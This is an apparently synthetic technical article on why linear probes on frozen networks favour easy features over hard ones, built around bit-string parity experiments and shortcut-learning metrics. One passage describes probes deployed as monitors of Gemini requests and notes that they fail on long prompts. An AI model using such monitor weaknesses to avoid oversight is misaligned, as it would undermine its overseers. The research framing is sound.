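# Shortcut reliance in linear classifiers on frozen representations when an easy and a hard feature both predict the label

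## Probes, frozen representations and two features that predict the same label

A linear probe is a small classifier trained on the internal activations of a frozen neural network. Probes are common in machine learning because they take little compute to train and are easy to analyse. Often two properties of the input both predict the label, one easy for the network to compute and the other hard. The probe then tends to rely on the easy one, even if the network has learned to compute both without error.

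### Networks, representations and probes

A neural network computes its output in layers, each of which takes a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, and applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum. A common choice is the rectifier, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs match the examples well enough. A layer's activations are the numbers it produces for an input. The full list, often hundreds or thousands long, is the network's representation of the input at that layer. Freezing a network means no longer changing its weights, so the same input always gives the same representation.

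A probe for a yes-or-no label has one weight per activation and one constant. If x is the representation, the probe's score is w·x + b: multiply each activation by its weight, add everything up, add b. A positive score means one class and a negative score the other. With the two classes written as y = +1 and y = −1, logistic regression picks the w and b that make the average of

log(1 + e^(−y(w·x + b)))

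as small as possible over the training samples. This loss is close to zero when the score is large and has the right sign, and it grows roughly in step with the score when the sign is wrong. Practitioners usually add a penalty τ‖w‖² on large weights, which is the form that Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, analyse. The problem is convex, meaning that it has no false minima in which the fit could get stuck, and with the penalty there is a single best w. So what a fully trained probe relies on follows from the representation, the labels and τ. Luck in the starting point doesn't come into it, as it does for deep networks.

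The name "probe" comes from Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, who compared probes to thermometers because they take readings at many places without changing the network. They put probes along ResNet-50, an image network trained to sort photographs into the classes of the ImageNet dataset. A probe on the raw pixels misclassified 99% of the validation images. The error was still above 75% halfway through the network and fell to 31% at the last block. No layer can add information about the input that the previous layer lacked, so the error fell because the later layers put the information into a form that a weighted sum can pick out. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion next to the same file printed as hexadecimal digits. The digits contain everything in the picture, but a person reading them would not recognize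 the lion.

People train probes for several reasons. One is to reuse a network that was expensive to train, since each new task needs only a new w and b. Another is to learn what a network encodes. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) gives the example of a network that classifies the sentiment of a text, with a probe that tries to recover parts of speech from its activations. More recently, people have used probes as monitors. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to flag requests to Google's Gemini model for help with cyberattacks. The model has already computed its activations, so the only extra computation is the probe's own. Their best probes, which were more elaborate than linear ones, did about as well as a language model given the same job, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Google DeepMind has since deployed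 such probes. But probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, which matters because a monitor has to work on inputs unlike its training data.

A monitor or transferred classifier that relies on the wrong feature makes wrong decisions when conditions change. When a probe is used to study a network, its decisions hardly matter, but relying on the wrong feature may lead to a false conclusion about what the network encodes.

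### A string of bits with two signals in it

Photographs and sentences have too many properties to show cleanly which ones a probe relies on. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) uses a much simpler input, a string of 32 bits. One bit is called A, four others are called W, X, Y and Z, and the rest are noise. A feature is any function of the input, and two features matter here. The easy feature is the value of A. The hard feature is the parity of the other four bits, (W + X + Y + Z) mod 2, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1 and 0 otherwise. If A is 1 and the four bits are 0111, both features are 1. If the four bits are 0110 instead, the hard feature is 0 and the two features disagree.

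Parity is hard for a linear classifier. Flipping any one of the four bits flips the parity, whatever the others are, so in random strings no single bit is correlated with it. With plenty of data, the weights of a logistic regression trained to predict parity from the raw bits approach zero, and it performs at chance.

Hidden layers change this. Let s be the sum W + X + Y + Z, and suppose that a layer contains s along with three rectified units, max(0, s − 1), max(0, s − 2) and max(0, s − 3). Then

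s − 2·max(0, s − 1) + 2·max(0, s − 2) − 2·max(0, s − 3)

runs through 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 as s goes from 0 to 4. That is the parity, and it's a plain weighted sum of activations, exactly the kind of thing a linear probe can compute. A trained network will arrive at some arrangement of its own, probably a messier one. Lampinen and colleagues trained a four-layer network to report both features through separate outputs, and it reached perfect accuracy on each for strings outside the training set.

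A probe is then trained on that network's frozen representations to predict a new label, one that both features predict. A feature's predictivity is the probability that its value agrees with the label in the training data. For a balanced two-way label, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) had earlier trained whole networks on similar strings, holding the hard feature's predictivity at 0.9 and varying the easy feature's between 0.5 and 1. If both features have a predictivity of 0.9 and their errors are independent, they predict the same label on 82% of the training strings (0.9² + 0.1²) and different labels on the other 18%. If both have a predictivity of 1, they always predict the same label, and a probe that uses A fits the training labels exactly as well as one that uses the parity.

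### Decodable, strongly represented, used

With the network frozen, there are three things one might want to know about a feature, and people often slide from one to another.

To test whether a feature is decodable, researchers train a probe with the feature itself as the label and measure its accuracy on new inputs. The result can depend on which inputs they use. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a paper on vision-language-action models, which control robots, distinguishes weak from strong decodability. A feature is weakly decodable if the probe is accurate on inputs like its training data, and strongly decodable if the same probe stays accurate on inputs that the experimenters have deliberately altered. Accuracy on the two kinds of input can differ widely when features are correlated. For example, a probe trained to predict parity on strings in which A always equals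 the parity may reach 100% accuracy by using A.

How strongly does the network represent the feature? Lampinen and colleagues measure this by running a regression in the opposite direction, from the feature's value to the activations. The variance explained is the share of the representation's total variance that the regression accounts for:

R² = 1 − (mean of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (mean of ‖x‖²),

where x is the representation with its average subtracted and x̂ is the prediction from the feature alone. Take a made-up representation with just two activations, 10e and h, where e is the easy feature and h the hard one, each written as ±1 and independent of the other. Both features are perfectly decodable. But e explains 100/101 of the variance, about 99%, and h explains the remaining 1%. The trained bit-string network was lopsided in the same direction, with the easy feature explaining far more of the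 variance than the hard one.

Whether a particular probe uses a feature depends on the decisions it makes on its own task. Suppose the label always agrees with both the easy feature e and the hard feature h. The weights (0.1, 0) and (0, 1) then give identical scores on every training string, though the first probe follows only e and the second only h. A decoding accuracy of 100% for h is compatible with either probe. Telling them apart requires inputs on which e and h differ.

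A related, older argument about probes is over whether the network uses the information a probe finds in it. Belinkov's main complaint is that people train the network and the probe separately, so a successful probe is evidence of what the representation contains but doesn't show whether the network's output depends on it. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) make this point one of their principles in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, and recommend changing or removing the information to see whether the behaviour follows. Lampinen and colleagues did roughly this for the bit strings. When they shifted the representation along one feature's direction, the network's answer about that feature flipped on every string, while its answers about the other feature stayed the same (only an extremely large shift along the hard feature's direction disturbed the easy answers). So the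 network depends on both features, including the parity, even when a probe neglects it.

### What makes a feature easy

A feature's predictivity can be counted from the data, but it doesn't fully explain what a classifier ends up using. Classifiers sometimes favour one of two equally predictive features, or even the less predictive of the two. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) use the term "availability" for the factors that make a model more likely to use a feature than its statistics alone would warrant. They vary availability through amplification, which multiplies a feature's contribution to the input by a constant to make it larger relative to the other feature's, and through nesting, which passes the feature through extra random nonlinear layers before it enters the input, so that a model has more transformations to undo. In images,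 a patch of colour becomes more available when it covers more pixels.

A is clearly easier than the parity. Hermann and Lampinen define a feature's difficulty by the least complex network that can extract it, and a single linear layer is enough for A. The parity needs a deeper network, as well as more training steps and more examples before the network generalises. Even before any training, a linear classifier recovers A with at least 98% accuracy from the upper layers of a network with random weights. Hermann and Lampinen also found that some features are easier to decode than others in untrained image networks, with colour the easiest, then shape, then texture.

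These measures agree here, but they all depend on the kind of network and how the input is encoded. A unit that computed cos(πs) instead of a rectified sum would give the parity in one step. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, say that ease of learning depends on the architecture, the training data, the loss function and the optimiser together. As an example, they trained a small fully connected network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. This location rule is linear in the pixels, since it only requires adding up the white in two of the quarters and subtracting the white in the other two, but it is a two-bit parity in terms of "left or right" and "top or bottom". The network learned the location rule, and its accuracy dropped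 to chance when the shapes moved. According to Geirhos and colleagues, a convolutional network could not have used this rule, because it applies the same filters everywhere in the picture.

Holstege and colleagues use yet another definition, in which a simple feature lies along a direction where the representation varies a lot (a direction with a large eigenvalue of the covariance matrix). In the two-activation example, e is simple in this sense because it is multiplied by 10. If h were multiplied by 10 instead, the parity would be the simple feature. This definition is closer to a probe's situation because the probe receives only the representation, so the network's difficulty in computing the parity can affect the probe only through its effect on the representation.

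### Shortcuts and what the designer wanted

The location rule for stars and moons is what Geirhos and colleagues call a shortcut, a decision rule that does well on the training data and on test data of the same kind but fails when conditions change. They also give examples from photographs. Networks that recognise cows on grass miss them on a beach, because grass was a good enough predictor of cows in the training data. Standard image networks classify a cat with the skin texture of an elephant as an elephant, because they rely largely on texture, while people rely on shape.

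In that last example, shape is the core feature because it defines the label, and texture is spurious because it only correlates with the label in the training data. The core feature is often the harder one, but not always, because which feature is core depends on what the designer intended. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". Difficulty can be measured on a network without knowing that intention. In the bit-string example, suppose the designer wants a parity detector and A happens to agree with the label nine times in ten. Then A is spurious, and a probe that uses it is relying on the wrong feature. If the designer wanted A instead, the same probe would be correct, and the spurious feature would be parity, the harder of the two.

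The 2024 survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* reports that researchers used the terms in its title informally for the same underlying problem, which split work on it into separate lines of research. *The Clever Hans Mirage*, a 2026 survey by Ye, Jiang and colleagues, roughly orders the terms, with spurious correlation as the broadest. Shortcut learning happens when a model relies on such a correlation because it is easier to learn than the relevant features. Simplicity bias, the tendency to prefer simple patterns to complex ones that predict as well or better, is one cause of shortcut learning.

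Ye and colleagues define a spurious attribute as one that is "non-predictive" of the label, even though such a feature may match the label on 90% of the training set. The definition makes sense if the match results from how somebody collected the data and need not hold in the next dataset. Hermann and colleagues define a shortcut feature as the more available and less predictive of two features, so their experiments identify shortcuts by two measurable quantities, availability and predictivity, rather than by which feature the designer wanted the model to use.

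Ye and colleagues describe simplicity bias as a tendency of deep networks during training. Holstege and colleagues locate a bias of the same name in fitting a linear classifier, such as a probe. With a frozen representation, the easy feature can therefore gain an advantage twice, first while the network trains, which determines how strongly it represents each feature, and again when somebody fits the probe.

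## How test samples that separate the two features reveal reliance

If A agrees with the parity on 95% of test strings, a probe that copies A is as accurate as one that reads the parity but is wrong on 5% of strings. Testing on more of these strings measures accuracy more precisely but doesn't distinguish the two probes. As an example with natural data, *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) describes two image classifiers that both detected glasses with strong accuracy while relying on different features.

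### Four cells

Two yes-or-no features divide the test samples into four cells, two where the features agree and two where they conflict. The table gives a made-up example in which the label is the hard feature and the features agree on 95% of samples drawn like the training data. The probe is right on 99% of the agreeing samples and 20% of the conflict samples.

| Easy feature | Hard feature (the label) | Share of ordinary test set | Share of equal-cell test set | Probe correct |
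|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 47.5% | 25% | 99% |
| 1 | 1 | 47.5% | 25% | 99% |
| 1 | 0 | 2.5% | 25% | 20% |
| 0 | 1 | 2.5% | 25% | 20% |

On the ordinary test set, the probe's accuracy is 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.20, or about 95%. The conflict samples hardly affect it because there are so few.

On the set with equal cells, the probe's answer matches the hard feature on (99% + 20%)/2 = 59.5% of samples. Because there are only two possible answers, every wrong answer on a conflict sample matches the easy feature. The probe therefore matches the easy feature on 80% of conflict samples and on (99% + 80%)/2 = 89.5% of all samples.

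A second probe, by comparison, predicts the hard feature correctly 95% of the time in every cell, and its ordinary accuracy is also 95%. But when the cells are equal in size, its predictions match the hard feature on 95% of samples and the easy feature on only 50%, which is chance.

### The test sets in use

The standard decorrelated test set has the same number of samples in each of the four cells, so knowing one feature gives no information about the other. This is easy to arrange with synthetic data, because the experimenter can generate as many samples as needed for each cell. With natural data, the usual method is to measure the accuracy in each cell and average the four numbers, which gives the same result as equal cells would.

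Lampinen and colleagues present the same idea as two tests. In the first, the features are independent and only the easy one predicts the label. In the second, only the hard one does. A probe that follows the easy feature does well on the first test and badly on the second. The probe in the table would score 89.5% and 59.5%. Hermann and Lampinen also measured reliance on each feature by making the other feature unpredictive in the test set. If the remaining feature matches the label only 90% of the time, even a classifier that follows it perfectly scores only 90%.

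Some studies use only conflict samples, while others compare them with agreeing samples. Hermann and colleagues built one test set of "congruent" photographs, where both features support the same label, and one of "incongruent" photographs, where they support opposing labels, and tracked the difference in accuracy. The congruent photographs serve as a baseline. An accuracy of 50% on conflict samples could come from a probe that predicts at random, or from one that reads both features perfectly and follows each half the time. The first would also get 50% on agreeing samples, while the second would get 100%. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* includes a similar warning about weak classifiers, such as those for dog breeds, whose errors often come from poor fitting or confusion between classes rather than from shortcuts.

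A baseline can also come from samples that lack the easy feature. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, looks for training texts that contain a surface cue associated with one label but have a different correct label. It then compares how often the classifier predicts the associated label on those texts and on texts without the cue. A statistically significantly higher rate on the texts with the cue counts as a sign of reliance. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) uses paired test sets, one with the spurious background sound and one without it, and keeps the samples of all the other classes identical. A classifier counts as having learned the shortcut if it does significantly better when the sound is present.

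The most common measure in robustness research is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy in the group where the classifier does worst. Each group is one combination of label and spurious feature. When the label is the hard feature and the easy one is spurious, the groups are the four cells, so the worst-group accuracy in the table is 20%. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports both this measure and the average over groups, which would be 59.5% here. In that study, classifiers chosen by ordinary validation accuracy did badly on the minority groups, where the spurious feature did not help.

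Worst-group accuracy measures harm more than reliance. Suppose the 20% accuracy on conflict samples were the average of 38% for one label and 2% for the other. The average over groups would stay at 59.5% and the probe would follow the easy feature as often as before, but worst-group accuracy would drop to 2%. A group can also have the lowest accuracy for reasons unrelated to the easy feature, such as blurred or mislabelled samples. Since the measure is defined by correct answers, someone must also decide first which feature the label should follow.

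### A reliance score and a fair comparison

Hermann and colleagues combine the two agreements into one number. Write e and h for the easy and hard features, with values above zero pointing to one class and values below zero to the other, and ŷ for the classifier's prediction, 1 or 0. Over n test points,

reliance = (2/n) · ( |Σ ŷ·sign(e)| − |Σ ŷ·sign(h)| ).

If the predictions are written as +1 and −1, the factor in front should be 1/n. On a set with equal cells, each term is the absolute value of twice the agreement minus one. The formula uses absolute values because a classifier that predicts the opposite of a feature is still using it. For the probe in the table, the terms are 0.79 for the easy feature and 0.19 for the hard one, so its reliance is 0.60. Scores range from +1 for a classifier that always follows the easy feature to −1 for one that always follows the hard feature.

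If both sums are positive, the agreeing cells cancel out, and the score is the share of conflict samples on which the classifier follows the easy feature minus the share on which it follows the hard one, here 0.80 − 0.20. A score of 0 is therefore ambiguous, because a classifier can get it by guessing or by weighing both features equally. It's better to report the two terms as well.

Hermann and colleagues compute the score on an artificial grid. Their features are continuous, so they take 30 evenly spaced values of each and test the classifier on all 900 combinations. Each of the four cells contains 225 points, some near the class boundary and some far from it.

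But how much reliance is too much? When neither feature predicts the label perfectly, a classifier can often do better by combining them, and some use of the easy feature is then statistically right. Hermann and colleagues therefore subtract the reliance of a Bayes-optimal classifier, the one that makes the fewest errors possible given how the data arise:

shortcut bias = reliance of the model − reliance of the optimal classifier.

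Within each class of the synthetic data, each feature follows a bell curve and the two features have a correlation of 0.6. Linear discriminant analysis gives the optimal classifier for data like these. Let μₑ and μₕ be the distances, in standard deviations, from the class averages of the easy and hard features to the midpoint between the classes. The optimal weights are proportional to μₑ − 0.6μₕ for the easy feature and μₕ − 0.6μₑ for the hard one.

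A predictivity of 0.9 corresponds to a μ of 1.28. If both features have this predictivity, the optimal weights are equal and the optimal reliance is 0, so any positive score is bias. If the easy feature's predictivity drops to 0.85 (μ = 1.04), the optimal weights are about 0.27 for the easy feature and 0.66 for the hard one. The optimal classifier then relies more on the hard feature but still uses the easy one, and a model that did the same would have no shortcut bias.

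The correction also changes how to read the table. The label in the table is the hard feature, so the optimal classifier ignores the easy one and scores −1. The probe's shortcut bias is therefore 0.60 − (−1) = 1.60. Hermann and colleagues give the range of the bias as −1 to +1, which can't be right when the optimal score is close to −1, but the comparison is still useful. If the two features agree on every training sample, the training data favour neither, so deciding which one the optimal classifier should use requires outside knowledge of what the label means.

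### Rare, edited and unlabelled samples

All of these tests require knowing both features and labelling the samples for them. This is trivial for bit strings, but for a probe on a language model, the easy feature may be something nobody has thought of. A test that separates the hard feature from one suspected shortcut can miss another. A test can also misidentify the shortcut. A probe that seems to rely on the grass in photographs of cows may be relying on the colour green, and a test set that varies grass and green together would not distinguish them.

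Conflict samples are also scarce when the correlation is strong. If the two features agree on 95% of samples, a test set of 1,000 contains about 50 conflict samples, or about 25 in each of the two conflict cells. An accuracy of 20% measured on 50 samples has a 95% margin of error of roughly 11 percentage points. Worst-group accuracy is less reliable than average accuracy, because the lowest of several noisy estimates tends to be below the true worst-group accuracy.

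When test samples that separate the two features are scarce, researchers can edit ordinary samples instead. *HullProbe* (2026) does this for ship classifiers. It measures a flip rate, the fraction of correctly classified images whose prediction changes when the ship's hull is recoloured or replaced. To check this measure, its developers planted a shortcut. The label depended on the superstructure, but the hull's appearance agreed with it on 90% of the training images. They then trained classifiers with five methods that remove the shortcut to different degrees, and compared the flip rates with worst-group accuracy on balanced test images. Classifiers with higher flip rates had lower worst-group accuracy, with a correlation of −0.97 over 35 configurations for recoloured hulls and −0.94 over 45 for replaced ones. So the flip rate ranks classifiers well where worst-group accuracy can be measured.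 It cannot be measured on natural photographs, and the paper does not present the flip rate as a ground truth there.

Editing a sample can make it unusual in other ways. A cow cut out of a meadow and pasted onto a beach has unnatural edges and the wrong lighting, and a probe may fail on it for those reasons. In the replacement test for *HullProbe*, the planted images of both classes had the same kind of seam, so the seam did not predict the label. Naturally occurring conflict samples have no seams but may also be unusual. For example, photographs of cows on beaches might show the animals from farther away.

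Finally, low accuracy on conflict samples can have different causes. The probe in the table gets only 20% of them right. The representation may barely contain the hard feature, in which case no linear probe could do much better, or the hard feature may be perfectly decodable but given too little weight by the probe. Distinguishing these explanations requires training a second probe on data in which the features are decorrelated, to see how well a linear classifier could have done.

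### Why the weights are a poor substitute

Reading a linear probe's weights without using test samples can mislead, and one reason is that the weights depend on the scale of the activations. In the earlier representation with two activations, 10e and h, the weights (0.1, 1) give the score e + h. Both features count equally in this score, although one weight is ten times the other. Rescaling every activation to the same variance fixes this particular problem.

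Correlation between activations is harder to deal with. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) explain the problem in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. Researchers who used classifiers to decode brain recordings had been taking large weights as evidence that a brain region was involved in a task. In the paper's simplest example, one sensor records the signal of interest plus a heartbeat, s + d, and another records only the heartbeat, d. Subtracting the second from the first recovers s exactly, so the best weights are 1 and −1. These are equally large, even though the second sensor records none of the signal.

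A classifier can even give more weight to the uninformative channel. In another example, the class averages are +1.5 and −1.5 on channel 1 and zero for both classes on channel 2. Within each class, the variances are 1.02 and 0.15 and the covariance is −0.30. The optimal classifier gives channel 2 twice the weight of channel 1 because adding it cancels noise in channel 1. The score's correlation with the label is 0.92, compared with 0.83 for channel 1 alone. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) calls such an input a suppressor variable and gives the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a good model has to use age to correct for that rise.

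The sign of a weight can also mislead. If the easy feature's predictivity in the synthetic data of Hermann and colleagues is lowered to 0.7 and the hard feature's stays at 0.9, the formula above gives the best possible classifier a weight of about −0.24 on the easy feature and 0.97 on the hard one. The easy feature's weight is negative even though the feature agrees with the label 70% of the time.

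Haufe and colleagues propose converting the weights w into an activation pattern. For a single score, the pattern is proportional to Σw, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, and Σw gives the covariance of each activation with the classifier's score. In the two-channel example, the pattern is proportional to (1, 0), which correctly leaves out channel 2. According to Haufe and colleagues, the raw weights can be read as an activation pattern only if the channels are uncorrelated, which hardly ever happens in real recordings. The conversion is still used for brain recordings, for instance in *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain*.

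The pattern shows where a signal appears, but it doesn't identify which of two correlated features a probe uses. Suppose e and h agree on 95% of samples, so that their correlation is 0.9, and the activations are again 10e and h. A probe that uses only e, with weights (0.1, 0), has the pattern (10, 0.9). A probe that uses only h, with weights (0, 1), has the pattern (9, 1). The two probes make opposite predictions on every conflict sample, yet their patterns are almost the same, because on data like the training data each feature covaries with the score of the probe that uses the other. The raw weights are a better guide here, but only because each activation carries a single feature. In a real network both features are spread over many activations, so we have to test the probe to find out how it uses them.

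### Accurate concept probes that miss the concept

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, looked for this problem in probes that detect objects. Researchers often train a probe to tell images with a concept, such as a horse, from images without it. They then treat the direction of the probe's weights as the network's representation of "horse", and commonly judge that direction by the probe's accuracy. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained such probes for 148 concepts on a late layer of ResNet-50, using 50 images with the concept and 50 without it. The layer has far more activations than there were training images, and a linear classifier could fit the training labels perfectly for every concept, so many different directions were compatible with perfect training accuracy.

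For each concept they also built a deliberately misaligned probe. For horses, for example, they ran the ordinary probe on images without horses and collected 50 that it wrongly flagged. They then trained a second probe to separate these false positives from other horse-free images, so its training data contained no horses. On the same held-out images, the ordinary probes averaged 81% accuracy and the misaligned ones 74%, with chance at 50%. The average cosine similarity between the two directions for a concept was 0.62 (1 would mean identical directions, 0 unrelated ones). For comparison, the ordinary probes for "sink" and "toilet", which often occur in the same rooms, had a similarity of 0.44.

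The 74% is strong evidence that a probe can be fairly accurate without any example of its concept, but weaker evidence about how much the ordinary probe relies on background. The false positives are images that the ordinary probe scores highly, and both probes train on the same ordinary negatives, so the training setup itself makes the two probes somewhat similar. A false positive for "horse" might also be a cow, in which case the second probe could be picking up legs and a brown coat, which are at least parts of what a horse looks like. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues count any feature as spurious if it predicts the concept but isn't causally necessary for it, so their definition includes a brown coat as well as a pasture.

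Their second test is closer to the conflict samples described above. They replaced the backgrounds of the test images with random images that did not contain the concept, and called accuracy on these images "hard accuracy". The ordinary probes fell from 82.9% to 55.1%, just above chance. They also trained probes to match the object's outline in the image. These probes had a much lower ordinary accuracy, 63.3%, but kept 59.0% on the new backgrounds. Ordinary accuracy therefore ranks the two methods in the wrong order if the goal is to detect the object itself.

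It is less certain how much of the drop comes from relying on backgrounds, because replacing them also makes the images look unnatural. None of the ten kinds of probe compared got above 61% on the edited images. All of them may rely on the background, or the network may represent pasted objects poorly. Training a probe on images with random backgrounds would help decide between these explanations by showing how much of the concept remains linearly decodable after the edit.

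Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also used the difference between the two classes' average activations as a probe. With two classes, this difference is proportional to the covariance of the activations with the label, so it is close to the activation pattern of Haufe and colleagues. The probe reached 80.4% accuracy on normal images and 53.5% on the edited ones, slightly worse than logistic regression on both. More training data improved logistic regression but not this probe. Their explanation is that single counterexamples have little influence on an average. If 99 of 100 horse photographs show a pasture, the one without a pasture hardly changes the average, but logistic regression can shift its boundary to accommodate it.

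## Controlled experiments: probes on networks that have learned both features

A probe may classify photographs by their background because the network never learned to represent the object well. Lampinen and colleagues ruled out this explanation by training networks until they computed both an easy and a hard feature correctly, and only then fitting new classifiers to the frozen representations. Most of their paper is about the representations. The classifiers appear in one short experiment at the end, which is hard to interpret without the earlier measurements.

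### Training a network to report two features

The inputs are the bit strings from the earlier example. The network has four hidden layers of 256, 128, 64 and 64 units, and two outputs, one for the value of A and one for the parity of W, X, Y and Z. Each hidden unit applies a leaky rectifier, which multiplies negative numbers by 0.01 instead of setting them to zero. Training uses plain gradient descent on all 4,096 training strings at each step, with a learning rate of 0.001, for up to 500,000 steps.

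The main text describes 32-bit strings, but the appendix describes 64-bit strings. Even 32 bits allow more than four billion strings, so a network that classifies every test string correctly can't have done it by memorising whole strings. According to the appendix, the main experiments copied the value of A into four input positions so that the easy feature took up as many inputs as the hard one.

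In these strings, A and the parity are each 1 half the time and are independent, so the network can't use A as a stand-in for the parity. Once computed, each feature determines one output. If the network represents one feature more strongly, the reason can't be that the task needs it more.

Lampinen and colleagues study the last hidden layer. Each output is a weighted sum of its 64 activations, so the network's output weights are two linear classifiers on those activations. Perfect accuracy on both outputs therefore shows that a linear classifier can read either feature from this layer.

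### Ten times the variance

For a yes-or-no feature, the variance explained has a simple geometric form:

R² = p(1 − p)·‖d‖² / V.

Here p is the share of strings in which the feature is 1, V is the total variance of the representation, and the vector d is the difference between the average representations of strings with values 1 and 0. For a balanced feature, p(1 − p) is 1/4, so R² depends only on how far apart the two averages are relative to the total variance. Lampinen and colleagues fit the regression on one set of strings and compute R² on another, so that overfitting doesn't inflate it.

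*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up for neuroscientists, reports that the easy feature explains over 50% of the variance and the hard feature around 5%. A tenfold difference in variance means the average representations for A = 0 and A = 1 are √10, or about 3.2, times as far apart as those for even and odd parity.

The easy feature's lead also grew during training. In one run that Lampinen and colleagues followed unit by unit, the network reached 100% test accuracy on the easy feature after 1,000 steps. It began to learn the hard feature only after about 27,000 steps and reached 100% on it after 43,500. In their networks generally, the variance due to the easy feature kept increasing long after the network had mastered it, especially while accuracy on the hard feature was rising fastest. This increase was absolute, since they divided every measurement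 by the total variance at the end of training. They suspect "some cooperative pressure" between the features but do not identify a mechanism.

The units that ended up with the most variance from the parity were those that had started with the most variance from A, and their response to A grew as they came to encode the parity. So even the units that encode the hard feature mostly respond more strongly to the easy one.

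Examining only a representation's top principal components, the directions in which it varies most, can miss the parity altogether. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the first two components of one network's representation, the network's accuracy on A was still perfect, but its accuracy on the parity stayed at chance until they kept at least four. When they removed the top components instead, accuracy on the easy feature fell first.

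They also trained networks on the parity together with one, two, three or four easy features. The parity appeared along the third component when there was one easy feature, and each additional easy feature moved it back by one, to the sixth with four. In a network that computes hundreds of features, a hard one could end up very far down the list of components. People sometimes reduce a representation to its leading components before fitting a probe, which can discard the hard feature. In the network above, a probe fitted to two components could not have used the parity, whatever its training data.

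The geometry also fits the earlier intervention experiment, in which the shift was a multiple of d. Flipping the network's answer about the parity took a smaller shift than flipping its answer about A, as one would expect if the parity's two values lie about a third as far apart. Lampinen and colleagues raise the possibility that, for the same reason, noise in the activations might damage the hard feature sooner. In the follow-up, they caution that a strong shift in any intervention can overwhelm other parts of the representation that normally contribute to the same answer. A successful flip therefore shows that a direction is sufficient to change the answer, but other parts of the representation may still matter.

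### Why the easy feature gets more of the variance

The network learns the easy feature first, which might explain that feature's larger share of the variance. To test this, Lampinen and colleagues trained some networks on one feature until they had mastered it and then added the other. Starting with the easy feature made little difference, since networks learn it first anyway. Starting with the hard feature, a parity, narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The parity explained more variance at first, but soon after the network started learning the easy feature, that feature explained more.

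Another cause is that a network can compute a nonlinear feature in several ways. For example, it can compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1, as "at least one, and not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". These methods leave different intermediate results in the representation. A linear feature such as A doesn't vary in this way, because all the simple ways of encoding it are the same up to a linear transformation.

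Intermediate results can account for nearly all of a layer's variance. The hand-built layer from the bit-string example consists of the sum s = W + X + Y + Z and three rectified units. For random bits, the pattern of the four bits explains all of the layer's variance, but their parity explains only about 1%. The activation with the largest variance is s, and parity explains none of that variance because s averages 2 for both even and odd strings.

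Lampinen and colleagues checked whether something similar was happening in their trained networks. They gave the regression one indicator for each of the 16 possible patterns of the four bits, so it could account for any function of those bits, including all the intermediate results. They did this for six hard features, ranging from "all four bits are 1" to parity. The easy feature still explained much more variance than all the patterns combined when the network had learned both features together. The gap vanished when the network had learned the hard feature first, and in some cases the hard feature's patterns explained slightly more. Removing the gap therefore required both training on the hard feature first and counting the variance explained by all the patterns.

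The difference between the two ways of counting matters for a probe, though. If the probe's label follows the parity of W, X, Y and Z, nothing else the layer encodes about them helps predict the label. A network could represent the hard feature's inputs with as much variance as the easy feature and still separate even strings from odd ones only weakly.

Another experiment varied how often the features were present. The networks learned two easy and two hard features. One feature of each difficulty had the value 1 in half of the strings, and the other had it in 10%. The networks reached perfect accuracy on all four, but the rare features explained less variance than the common ones of the same difficulty. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that a rare feature in effect gets fewer updates, so the network learns it later.

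However, some of that difference could come from the measure. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 for a feature present half the time and 0.09 for one present 10% of the time. If a network separated the two values of each feature by the same distance, the rare feature would explain only 36% as much variance as the common one. Comparing the distances ‖d‖ would show whether the network represents rare features more weakly.

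Changes to the architecture and the training method mostly had modest effects:

| Change | Effect on the easy feature's lead |
|---|---|
| More layers | Larger |
| Wider layers | Little change |
| tanh units instead of leaky rectifiers | Somewhat smaller |
| Smaller initial weights | Somewhat larger |
| Easy feature copied into four or eight inputs instead of one | Slightly larger |
| Any of seven optimisers, without dropout | Similar for all |

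Dropout, which switches off a random fraction of the units at each training step, was the exception. Its effect depended on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. With plain gradient descent and its variant AdaGrad, the easy feature kept its lead wherever the networks learned. With the other five optimisers, including the widely used Adam, the lead disappeared or reversed at moderate or high dropout rates.

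The reversal occurred only when training had fully converged. When the networks got the hard feature right on 90–95% of test strings, the easy feature still explained more variance. Lampinen and colleagues expect large models to resemble this earlier stage, since developers rarely train them to convergence on complex tasks. This is a reasonable guess, but they tested it only on small models. In the follow-up, they write that the biases generally persist under dropout, which somewhat overstates the results for bit strings.

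### Images and sequences

Image networks are a clearer exception. Lampinen and colleagues generated pictures of single objects in ten colours, ten textures and ten shapes, and trained networks to predict all three properties. Colour was the easiest because any one pixel of the object reveals it. The networks learned colour first and shape last.

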